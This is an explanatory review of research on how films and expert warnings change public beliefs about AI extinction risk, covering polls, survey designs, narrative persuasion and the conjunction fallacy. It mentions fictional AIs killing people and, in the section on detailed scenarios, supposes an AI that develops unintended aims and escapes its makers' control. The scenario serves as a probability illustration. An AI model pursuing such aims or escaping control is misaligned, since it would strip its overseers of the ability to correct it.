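# How fiction and expert argument change public beliefs about AI risk

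## What counts as a belief about AI risk, and how researchers measure a change in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) poses dangers of very different sizes. Immediate harms are those AI already causes or may soon cause, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, misinformation and harm to children. Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Few people can check how large any of these dangers is, so they rely on what they have watched, read and heard, and for decades much of that was fiction.

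Films showed dangerous machines to mass audiences long before many experts began to warn the public. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a ship's computer kills members of its crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a military network tries to wipe out humanity. Expert argument, meaning reasons or warnings from someone introduced as knowing the subject, became regular front-page news only in 2023. Which shapes what people now believe, the films or the expert argument?

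If someone watches *The Terminator* and later says they fear AI, the film may not be the cause. They might have come to fear AI anyway, or watched the film because they already did. "Fears AI" can also describe several different attitudes. The person may think extinction is likely, or think it unlikely and dread it all the same. They may consider AI much less important than paying the rent, and they may or may not want a law about it.

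### Probability, worry, salience and policy

A person's belief about a risk has four parts that studies often combine. Perceived probability is how likely the person thinks the harm is. Worry is how much it troubles them. Salience is how readily the issue comes to mind and how high they rank it among public problems. Policy support is what they want governments or companies to do. A message can change one part without changing the others, so a claim that a film "changed views on AI" means little unless we know which part changed.

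Polls in the United States and Australia find widespread concern about AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, 52% said "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% two years before. Neither question mentioned a specific danger, but in the spring YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how concerned they were about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (faked video and audio)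 and 45% about AI replacing human jobs, so concern about extinction is common but less intense than concern about immediate harms.

Perceived probability needs a separate question, and the answers depend heavily on whether people respond in words or numbers. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. In April, the same researchers had offered a scale of words instead, and estimated that 66% of the public thought extinction "not at all likely". Some people may have changed their minds, since a famous expert warning came out between the two surveys. But everyday worry about AI barely changed over those weeks, so the switch from words to numbers probably explains most of the difference.

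Salience is a separate matter. Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the autumn 2026 figures from its *Most Important Problem* table, the category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1%, compared with 26% for government and 17% for the cost of living.

A person can think a risk is probable without it being salient to them. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI and 6% listed AI among their two top issues. A quarter of the whole sample expected extinction but did not list AI. About 2% expected extinction and did list it, which is roughly one in thirteen of those expecting extinction and barely above the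 6% among all voters. The title's "don't care" goes too far, since people care about many issues that don't fit in a list of two. Still, voters who expected extinction seem to have been little or no likelier than voters overall to treat AI as a political priority.

Support for regulating AI is also high. YouGov asked, "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be" regulated more or less, with options from much more to much less; 48% chose much more, 27% somewhat more, and 4% any degree of less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" in regulating AI, and 68% answered too little. Such figures depend on the wording of the question. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, found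 that 57% of likely voters backed a ban on a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards.

People's policy views can also change while their expectations about AI stay about the same. The Annenberg researchers surveyed the same 1,241 people in late winter and again in summer 2026. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

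For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as "AI considers humans as a threat", separately for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely but less risky than the public did. So an expert can convince an audience that something will happen without alarming them, but a warning has to do both.

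### The 2023 statement

The best-known expert warning about AI is a single sentence, which calls on the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as a priority on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. It appeared on 30 May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The German broadcaster DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the statement was kept short because, according to its preamble, people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a short text might help them do so.

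The sentence gives no probability of extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen. Any force it has comes from its signatories. Pollsters adopted it immediately because they could simply ask people whether they agreed with it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked this of the audience at a Harvard book talk and compared the results with polls by the AI Policy Institute and the Harvard Undergraduate Association.

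| Pollster | Who answered | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2,407 US adults | June 2023 | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association | 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at the talk, beforehand | March 2026 | 93% |
| Kestin and Soares | the same 89, afterwards | March 2026 | 96% |

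The wording never changed, so the differences in agreement come from who answered, when and in what setting. People can also agree with the statement without worrying much about AI. In the Rethink Priorities survey, where 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, an estimated 68% of the public worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all, and the researchers warned that agreeing with the statement doesn't necessarily mean supporting any particular law. Most people will agree that AI belongs on a list of extinction risks when the list is read to them, but few name it themselves. When Rethink Priorities asked about 1,500 British adults in 2024 to name likely causes of human extinction unprompted, 9% mentioned AI and 58% climate change.

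These polls can't show how many minds the statement changed, because no pollster asked the same questions of a comparable group that hadn't been shown it. In April 2023, a month before the statement came out, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults its question about the end of the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Three years later the figures were almost the same, at 18% and 27%. Either the expert warnings had no effect on this worry, or something else offset the increase they caused. Because people were already worried before the statement, fiction could be a source of the worry, but by then news about ChatGPT and an earlier open letter calling for a pause in AI development had also reached the public.

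### Three designs and their weaknesses

A one-time survey of a sound sample shows researchers how common a belief is and which beliefs and habits go together, but not what causes what. Suppose people who watch a lot of science fiction fear AI more. The films may have frightened them, or anxious people may seek out films about what already worries them, which is reverse causation. A third trait, perhaps an interest in technology, may also lead people to both the films and the fear. Repeating the survey shows a trend but leaves the same difficulty. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer and has stayed within two points of that since. During those few months, ChatGPT spread, the 2023 statement came out, and news coverage surged, and researchers cannot tell from Pew's data how much each contributed to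 the rise.

In a pre/post survey, the same people answer before and after an exposure. Kestin and Soares ran one at an evening event where Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. They asked people for the probability that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Respondents were told to assume that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% over the evening. Because the same people answered both times, differences between groups cannot explain the rise, and few outside events could have affected their answers in so short a time.

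The obvious weakness is self-selection. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before anybody spoke was in the 40% to 60% band, whereas AI researchers asked nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both questionnaires. The results are therefore little guide to the views of people who would not have attended. The study also had no comparison group, such as volunteers hearing about another subject, so researchers could not separate the effect of the event from the effect of answering twice. People's answers change even without a talk. Among the Annenberg panellists, the correlation between a person's two answers on AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same place relative to everybody else. Such drift should be slight over an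 hour, but researchers who wait weeks between questionnaires can mistake it for persuasion.

A survey experiment randomly assigns some respondents to see a film clip or an expert's warning and others, the comparison group, to see something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because respondents do not choose what they see, their existing beliefs cannot determine their exposure, which rules out self-selection and reverse causation. However, the conditions differ from everyday life. Respondents watch or read what they are given, often for a few minutes and alone at a screen, and usually answer straight afterwards. The measured effect may fade within days, and it may never occur among people who would not have chosen to see the material. The result also depends on what the comparison group saw, since a warning will look more effective when compared with no message than with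 another warning.

Respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. Kestin and Soares concede that people who have just heard someone argue that AI may kill everyone could feel some pressure to raise their estimates, even in an anonymous poll. The evidence from online experiments is reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five common designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them the study's purpose did not change the effects. A review from experimental economics, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise concludes that good design normally deals with the problem. However, these findings may not hold in a lecture hall while the speaker is still on stage.

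### Effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of how widely they spread around the average). Suppose estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If people who watched a film average 35% and people who watched a nature documentary average 30%, then d = 5/25 = 0.2, a small effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the film group will give a higher figure than a randomly chosen person from the documentary group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the film had no effect.

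The effect size d depends on the spread of answers as well as the size of the shift. A 5-point rise gives d = 0.2 when answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, but d = 0.5 among students whose answers have a standard deviation of only 10. Pre/post studies can inflate d further if analysts divide by the standard deviation of individual changes instead of the standard deviation of answers. When answers before and after correlate at 0.9, this raises d from 0.2 to about 0.45. Probability estimates also seldom follow a bell curve. Rethink Priorities found a mean of 26% and a most common answer near 1%. With answers distributed like that, an average rise of 5 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 50 points.

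Surveys of viewing habits usually report a correlation, r, which can be converted to d with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.17 between watching science fiction and fearing AI gives a d of about 0.35. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a gap of nearly 9 points between heavier and lighter viewers. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, so it is only a rough guide when viewing is measured on a graded scale. The converted figure still doesn't show that watching science fiction causes fear. A d of 0.35 from a one-time survey may reflect less persuasion than a d of 0.2 from a survey experiment, because the 0.35 is partly due to viewers who already feared AI before they watched.

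## How a story changes what people believe

Suppose someone watches *The Terminator*, and two weeks later a pollster asks her how likely AI is to cause a disaster. For the film to have raised her estimate, several things must have happened in turn. She paid attention, became absorbed in the story and perhaps felt for one of the characters. While absorbed, she didn't object to the film's picture of intelligent machines. Some of its images stayed in her memory, came to mind when the pollster asked, and affected her judgment. Psychologists call this kind of belief change narrative persuasion. They have mostly tested the steps separately, with stories about crime, illness and prejudice, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

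### Attention and transportation

Stories start with an advantage because people choose to watch them. In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) reviewed 77 experimental comparisons and suggested that the main strength of stories may be the large and varied audiences they attract. They couldn't test this idea because no experiment they reviewed both compared stories with other messages and let people decline to watch.

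Experiments on what people choose to read suggest a limit to this advantage. People usually prefer material that agrees with them. In two experiments by Appel and colleagues (2016), one about refugees with 1,326 people and one about religious faith with 1,316, participants were more willing to read stories whose events fitted their own views, although the researchers had expected fiction to weaken or cancel that preference. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, offered people fictional stories, true stories or expository texts about migration. In the first of their two experiments, the preference for agreeable material was stronger for stories. An AI film may reach millions who would never attend a lecture on AI risk, but it may still miss people who think the subject is silly.

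After a story gets someone's attention, it can absorb them, a state researchers call transportation. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as "an integrative melding of attention, imagery, and feelings". They took the travel metaphor from psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with some of the facts of home and comes back slightly changed. They expected transported readers to disbelieve less, to experience the story almost as if it had happened to them, and to give weight to the views of sympathetic characters.

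To measure transportation, they wrote a 15-item questionnaire with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Their main test story, nine pages from a bestselling book about how people die, describes a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall. When they rewrote it so that a clown with bubbles made the girl giggle instead, the average transportation score fell from 74 to 62, on a scale from 15 to 105.

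In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read the murder story and then answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and the fairness of the world. The half who were more transported, or absorbed in the story, thought stabbings were more frequent than the other half did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But transportation was not randomly assigned, and students who already thought malls were dangerous may have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict transportation.

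The better evidence comes from an experiment with 258 students, in which the researchers varied transportation themselves. Everyone read a short story about a starving boy and his dog stranded on the ice, but the researchers gave some students instructions meant to keep them from getting involved. Those students had an average transportation score of about 59, compared with 64 for students who read normally, and their beliefs moved less towards those the story implied. Transportation is hard to prevent, though. In an earlier experiment, the researchers told some readers of the murder story to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old, and a number of them reported getting caught up in the story and forgetting the task.

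### Counterarguing and identification

According to the elaboration likelihood model, the best-known general theory of persuasion, a message changes minds durably when people think through its arguments and find them good. Stories seldom contain arguments, so Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, extended the model to entertainment that carries a message. They propose that people counterargue, or think of objections to a message, when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and that viewers who are following a plot mostly don't notice. A drama could therefore persuade people who would reject the same claim in a speech.

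Green and Brock looked for signs of this among 69 readers of the murder story. After the other questions, they asked the students to circle anything in the story that seemed false. The more transported half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less transported half about 10.5. Because the students did this after reading, the result shows that the more transported readers accepted the story more readily, but not what they were thinking as they read. When Green and Brock asked readers to list their thoughts, they got reactions such as "Horrifying", which they couldn't classify as arguments for or against anything.

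Identification is a related process in which a viewer temporarily takes on a character's perspective and goals. *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* (Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, 2010) showed people either a television drama about unplanned teenage pregnancy or a non-story programme on the same subject. Viewers who identified with the characters counterargued less. They also felt more vulnerable to an unplanned pregnancy, but only when the researchers asked again two weeks later. Transportation was associated with more counterarguing, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Viewers weren't randomly assigned to identify with a character, so the causes of these differences remain uncertain.

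Other results also suggest that these steps are less regular than the theory implies. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) gave the same story to different samples, and its effects on transportation and counterarguing varied substantially between them. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled studies that compared stories with non-story messages. They estimated that the stories' advantage through transportation was about 0.01, compared with 0.13 through other routes. They had only seven studies and little statistical power, so the true share may be larger. Still, transportation may be a good sign that a story is working without being the main reason it works.

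Identification matters for films about AI because the sympathetic character is sometimes the machine. A viewer of *The Terminator* identifies with the woman the machine is hunting and shares her fear of it. In a film about a lonely, gentle robot, identifying with the robot should make AI seem less threatening.

### Vivid images and later judgments

A pollster asks about AI after the viewer has finished the story, so her answer depends on what she remembers. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes a study by Gibson and Zillmann that compared statistics about carjackings with accounts of particular cases. The vivid cases distorted people's idea of the usual consequences of a carjacking, and did so more after a week than immediately.

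In *Availability: A Heuristic for Judging Frequency and Probability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, usually works because common things are easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easier to remember. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex the list contained more of, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

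Film can make a rare or unprecedented event as memorable as a famous name. Most people can check their fear of house fires against real fires they have seen or heard about. Nobody remembers a machine takeover, so for many people the easiest examples to recall are invented ones. However, this is an extrapolation from a finding about lists of names, and the experiment did not test whether people adjust their judgment when they remember that an image came from a film.

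### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that people exposed to a story held beliefs (r = 0.17, from 37 studies and 7,376 people) and attitudes (r = 0.19) closer to those in the story. The effect was r = 0.17 for intentions and r = 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues covered film, television and radio, and 63 of their comparisons compared a story with either no message or an unrelated one. The table puts both sets of results on the d scale, with 95% confidence intervals for the newer set.

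| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard | Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) |
| Behaviour | 0.47 | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) |
| Priority given to the issue | no estimate | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.46) |

If estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe again had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.32 would raise the average by 8 points. That is a considerable change for one story, but several things suggest that the usual effect is smaller. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.32 in laboratories, where people watch what the researcher puts on. In field experiments, which are closer to ordinary viewing, it was 0.11, which would be under 3 points on the same scale, and the interval included zero.

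The way Rahmani and colleagues recorded results may also have raised their averages. When a study gave no clear prediction about the direction of an effect, they recorded the effect's size without its sign. Two chance results of +0.1 and −0.1 would then average 0.1 instead of 0.

Publication bias could inflate the figures too, because journals publish striking results more readily than null results. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so this bias tends to make published small studies report larger effects than big ones. Rahmani and colleagues plotted effect size against precision and found an almost flat line (slope −0.004, p = 0.83). Oschatz and Marker ran a similar test on the delayed effects in their 14 studies and also found no clear sign of bias. However, a test on 14 studies could easily miss it, and Oschatz and Marker warned that researchers disagree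 about how best to detect it.

Fifty of the 63 comparisons concerned health or prejudice against some group, so applying the averages to AI is an extrapolation. The row on priorities is the closest match to salience, but it is based on only four studies, so the evidence is weakest on whether a story can move AI up people's list of top issues. Stories also seem to have only a small and uncertain advantage over non-story messages with the same content.

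### Whether the label "fiction" protects an audience

Experiments suggest that knowing a story is made up, as everybody knows *The Terminator* is, does little to protect people's beliefs from its influence. In 1991, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice had people read a story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a prank by his family and friends. The characters make claims about the world, some true and some false. One false claim is that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Readers who had seen the false version of a claim took longer afterwards to judge whether it was true.

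Prentice, Gerrig and a colleague later found that such stories also made readers agree more with the false claims, but only when the story took place at an unfamiliar university. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) reported three exact replications in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*. Readers again became more accepting of what the characters said, including blatantly false statements, but whether they knew the university made no consistent difference.

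Other researchers have kept the text the same and changed only its label. In Green and Brock's first experiment, some students read the mall murder as a news report from an Ohio newspaper, and others read it as a short story from a literary magazine. The groups were equally transported, and their beliefs didn't differ reliably. About a third of the students misremembered the label or couldn't recall it. Among those who remembered it, fiction readers in the first experiment thought violence more likely than news readers did, but in the second experiment, news readers' beliefs were closer to the story on two other measures.

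In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Malečkar went further and told some readers that the story was a fake, meaning its author had passed off invented events as true. The 186 participants, members of a British online panel, read either a version of the mall murder story or an unrelated story, then rated on a seven-point scale how dangerous they thought psychiatric patients were.

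| What readers were given | Average rating | Effect against the unrelated story (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | |
| Murder story, "non-fiction" | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Murder story, "fiction" | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Murder story, "fake" | 4.46 | 0.59 |

Fiction was as persuasive as non-fiction, and even the version labelled as fake had a sizeable effect. At most 40 people read each version of the murder story, and they answered questions immediately afterwards about the kind of person it had shown committing murder. The effects are much larger than the averages in the meta-analyses and are weak evidence of how much an ordinary film changes beliefs. The comparison between labels is more useful. Readers did understand the labels. In a separate survey by Appel and Malečkar, 135 students rated the trustworthiness of news stories at 4.15 out of 5, fiction at 2.71 and fakes at 1.70. But they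 also expected fiction to be the most absorbing, which may partly make up for their lower trust in it.

There is also a good reason why a fiction label has limited effect. It means that the events and people are invented, but novels and films still contain plenty of accurate information about cities, laws, jobs and illnesses, and readers reasonably learn from it. The label doesn't show which information is accurate. A viewer of *The Terminator* knows that the film's military network doesn't exist, but she may still come away thinking that a computer system could decide on its own to attack people, or that dangerous AI will have a metal body. Knowing that the plot is invented doesn't settle whether those claims about AI are true.

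### Effects that grow with time

Persuasive messages usually lose force over the following days and weeks. Appel and Richter tested whether fiction might gain force instead. Their version of the kidnapping story, adapted for readers in Cologne, contained 16 claims about the world, half of them false. Twenty-nine people answered questions about the claims immediately after reading the story, 29 others answered two weeks later, and 23 more read an unrelated story to provide a baseline. On a nine-point scale, the false claims reduced readers' agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks.

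Psychologists call a persuasive effect that grows after the message has ended a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people discount a message from an unreliable source, but later remember its content and forget where it came from. This explanation fits fiction well. Appel and Richter cite an experiment in which people could usually tell which information had come from a story shortly after reading it, but did worse after a delay, such as a week. Someone might remember a claim about AI but forget that it came from a film.

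The evidence that the effect grew is thin. Different people answered at the two times, and there were fewer than 30 in each group. Appel and Richter based their conclusion on the gap between true and false claims, which widened significantly, partly because agreement with the true claims happened to rise. For the false claims alone, the increase was 0.27 points, about one and a half times its standard error, which could easily be due to chance. Appel and Malečkar cite another study, by Jensen and colleagues, as support for effects that last or grow.

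Larger collections of studies do not show a story's effect growing over time. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a larger effect than non-story messages, by d = 0.14 immediately and d = 0.16 at follow-up, on average two months later. Those two figures did not differ significantly. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 in immediate tests and 0.20 in later ones. In studies that tested people both soon after a story and much later, the effect nearly always shrank. Most likely, the effects fade slowly and some of the change lasts for weeks or months.

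A story can also catch up with an expert without becoming more persuasive. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) distinguished the true sleeper effect from a "relative" one, in which a credible source loses its lead over a less credible one although neither gains influence. Suppose a scientist's warning raises people's estimate of the danger by 10 points today and a film raises it by 5, and a month later both effects have faded to 4 points.

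### Why a detailed scenario feels likelier

Storytellers add detail to make events easier to picture, but the detail also makes the events less probable. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. For example, a machine takeover that begins in a military laboratory can't be more likely than a machine takeover of any kind.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed how readily people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known example is Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. The longer description fits Linda better, and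 the students seem to have reported how well each description fit her as its probability.

Another of their experiments was closer to forecasts about AI. In 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension, so they judged the narrower event more than three times as likely. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

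Critics object that people may take "probable" to mean something like "believable", in which case their answers aren't mistakes about probability. The wording of the question does affect the answers. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked students about men in a health survey. When asked for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made this error. Counting cases makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other, but most people who have just watched a film don't count cases.

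For AI, suppose a film tells the following story. A company builds an AI more capable than people at nearly all work. The AI develops aims that its makers didn't intend and cannot correct. It then escapes their control and never gives it back. Give the first step a probability of 0.5. Give the second 0.4 if the first has happened, and the third 0.3 if both have happened. The chance of the whole story is

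0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06,

or 6%. The numbers are only for illustration. Someone who judges the story by how reasonable each step sounds might put it nearer 0.4, the average of the three. If the script adds that all this happens inside a military laboratory, and that detail has a probability of 0.25 given the rest, the chance falls to 1.5%. The film has probably become more gripping.

The 6% can also make the danger look too small, because it covers only one path to losing control and there may be others. If there were five such paths, each with a 6% chance, and no two could both happen, the chance of losing control by one of them would be 30%. A sceptic who shows that one scenario is improbable has therefore not shown that the danger is small. A detailed story can also be a good reason to raise an estimate if it draws attention to a path the listener had never considered. But the listener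 can't consistently rate that path as more probable than losing control by any path.

### Where the process breaks

Disbelief can interrupt a reader's absorption in a story. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), 152 students read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were more absorbed in it. Green measured both after the reading, so absorption may also have made the story seem more realistic. Appel and Malečkar's experiment gives some evidence that doubt reduces absorption, since readers who thought the murder story was a fake were less absorbed than those who took it for fiction (d = 0.43). Compared with the "non-fiction" label, the "fake" label weakened the story's effect on beliefs only among readers who enjoy thinking hard.

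People who dislike science fiction may not watch it at all, so it has no chance to change their beliefs. Experiments that assign stories can't detect this, which may be one reason effects are smaller outside the laboratory. Taste also matters among those who do read. In Appel and Malečkar's experiment, the murder story had more than twice as much effect on people who seek out strong emotions as on people who tend to avoid them. By the same logic, a frightening film about AI should have the most effect on viewers who enjoy being frightened.

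Rahmani and colleagues found nearly the same average effect for stories made to educate or persuade (0.23) as for stories made mainly to entertain (0.24). These averages don't support the prediction that a message that is too obvious will fail because people who notice an attempt to persuade them tend to resist it. The comparison isn't clean, because researchers mostly tested the educational stories in the field, where effects are smaller, and used them on different subjects. It also covers only the maker's purpose, and a film made to persuade may hide its purpose well. But it gives no reason to think that a drama loses its effect simply because somebody made it to warn people.

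Green and Appel (2024) explain in *Narrative Transportation* that memories which fit a story draw the reader further in, whereas memories that contradict it can make the reader critical and break the absorption. This may matter more and more for films about AI. Viewers in 1984 had no experience of talking to a machine, but someone who spends the working day correcting a chatbot's mistakes may find it hard to believe in an AI that outwits everyone.

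## Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

A single story usually changes beliefs only a little, but a science fiction fan may watch hundreds of films and episodes over a lifetime, and small effects could add up. In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues proposed that this happens with television. According to their cultivation theory, heavy viewers gradually come to think that the real world resembles the world on screen, because programmes show similar people and events year after year.

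Crime is the usual example. Someone who watches television every evening may overestimate the chance of being attacked (a first-order effect) and become afraid to walk alone at night (a second-order effect). For AI, the equivalent effects would be a higher estimate of the chance of disaster and more worry about it. *Does Really One in Ten Believe Capital Punishment Exists*, a replication study and meta-analysis, describes the underlying mistake as source confusion, in which heavy viewers take fiction for fact.

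Gerbner's theory was about television as a whole. Later researchers argued that genres differ too much to be treated as one, and that people who mostly watch one genre should absorb that genre's picture of the world. For example, American crime shows often feature the death penalty and are popular in countries that abolished it long ago. Researchers have asked whether fans in those countries come to believe that their own country still executes people. When Till, Arendt and Niederkrotenthaler took up this question in *The Relationship Between Crime-Related Television Viewing and Perceptions of the Death Penalty* (2021), they called the existing evidence inconclusive.

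The theory predicts that science fiction fans will fear AI more only if the genre mostly shows AI as dangerous. Much of it does, but the android Data in *Star Trek* and the rubbish-collecting robot in *Wall-E* are both likeable.

### Surveys of viewing and attitudes to AI

The clearest evidence that science fiction viewers fear AI more comes from the 2015 Chapman Survey of American Fears, a web survey of 1,541 adults chosen to represent the US population. Respondents rated their fear of AI, of robots that make their own decisions, of robots replacing workers and of people trusting AI to do work. The average rating was 1.93 on a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06, equivalent to a d of about 0.12 or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale. Viewing explained 0.4% of the variation in fear beyond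 what sex, age, education, income and employment explained.

The viewing question also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, which may have weakened the link. But fear of AI correlated much more strongly with fear of drones (0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23) than with viewing. Some people seem to be more fearful in general, and that predicts fear of AI better than their taste in films does.

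Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Given a list of things AI can do, 228 people ticked "take over the world" and 624 ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

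Nader and colleagues also compared people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically with people who thought it did not. The table gives percentages calculated from their published counts. The last two rows leave out respondents who took neither side on that question.

| Belief | Portrayals realistic | Portrayals unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
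| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

Nader and colleagues treat the first row as evidence that fiction can influence beliefs, and report a p-value of 0.005. But the counts for these two groups, 108 of 455 people and 33 of 175, give a p-value of about 0.19, so chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The other gaps are more convincing. People who found the portrayals realistic were more hopeful about AI and less likely to name job losses or surveillance, which isn't what we would expect if frightening films simply made people fear AI. The comparisons don't adjust for age or education, although younger and more educated respondents were more optimistic about AI.

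### The same people, six months apart

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful test, reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, from "nearly every day" to less than a few times a month, and whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers about AI into a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support. They controlled for total television viewing, politics, religion, trust in scientists, reliance on technology and demographics.

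In March, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support for AI, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Viewing didn't predict how support changed by autumn either. Judging by the standard error, the change in support among near-daily viewers could have been anywhere from about 0.1 points lower to 0.2 points higher than among people who rarely watched. The data therefore rule out a large drop in support, at least over six months. They are less informative about earlier years of viewing, whose effects would already have been present in the March answers. The scale also measured support for AI rather than fear of it, and someone can fear AI and still want the government to fund research on it.

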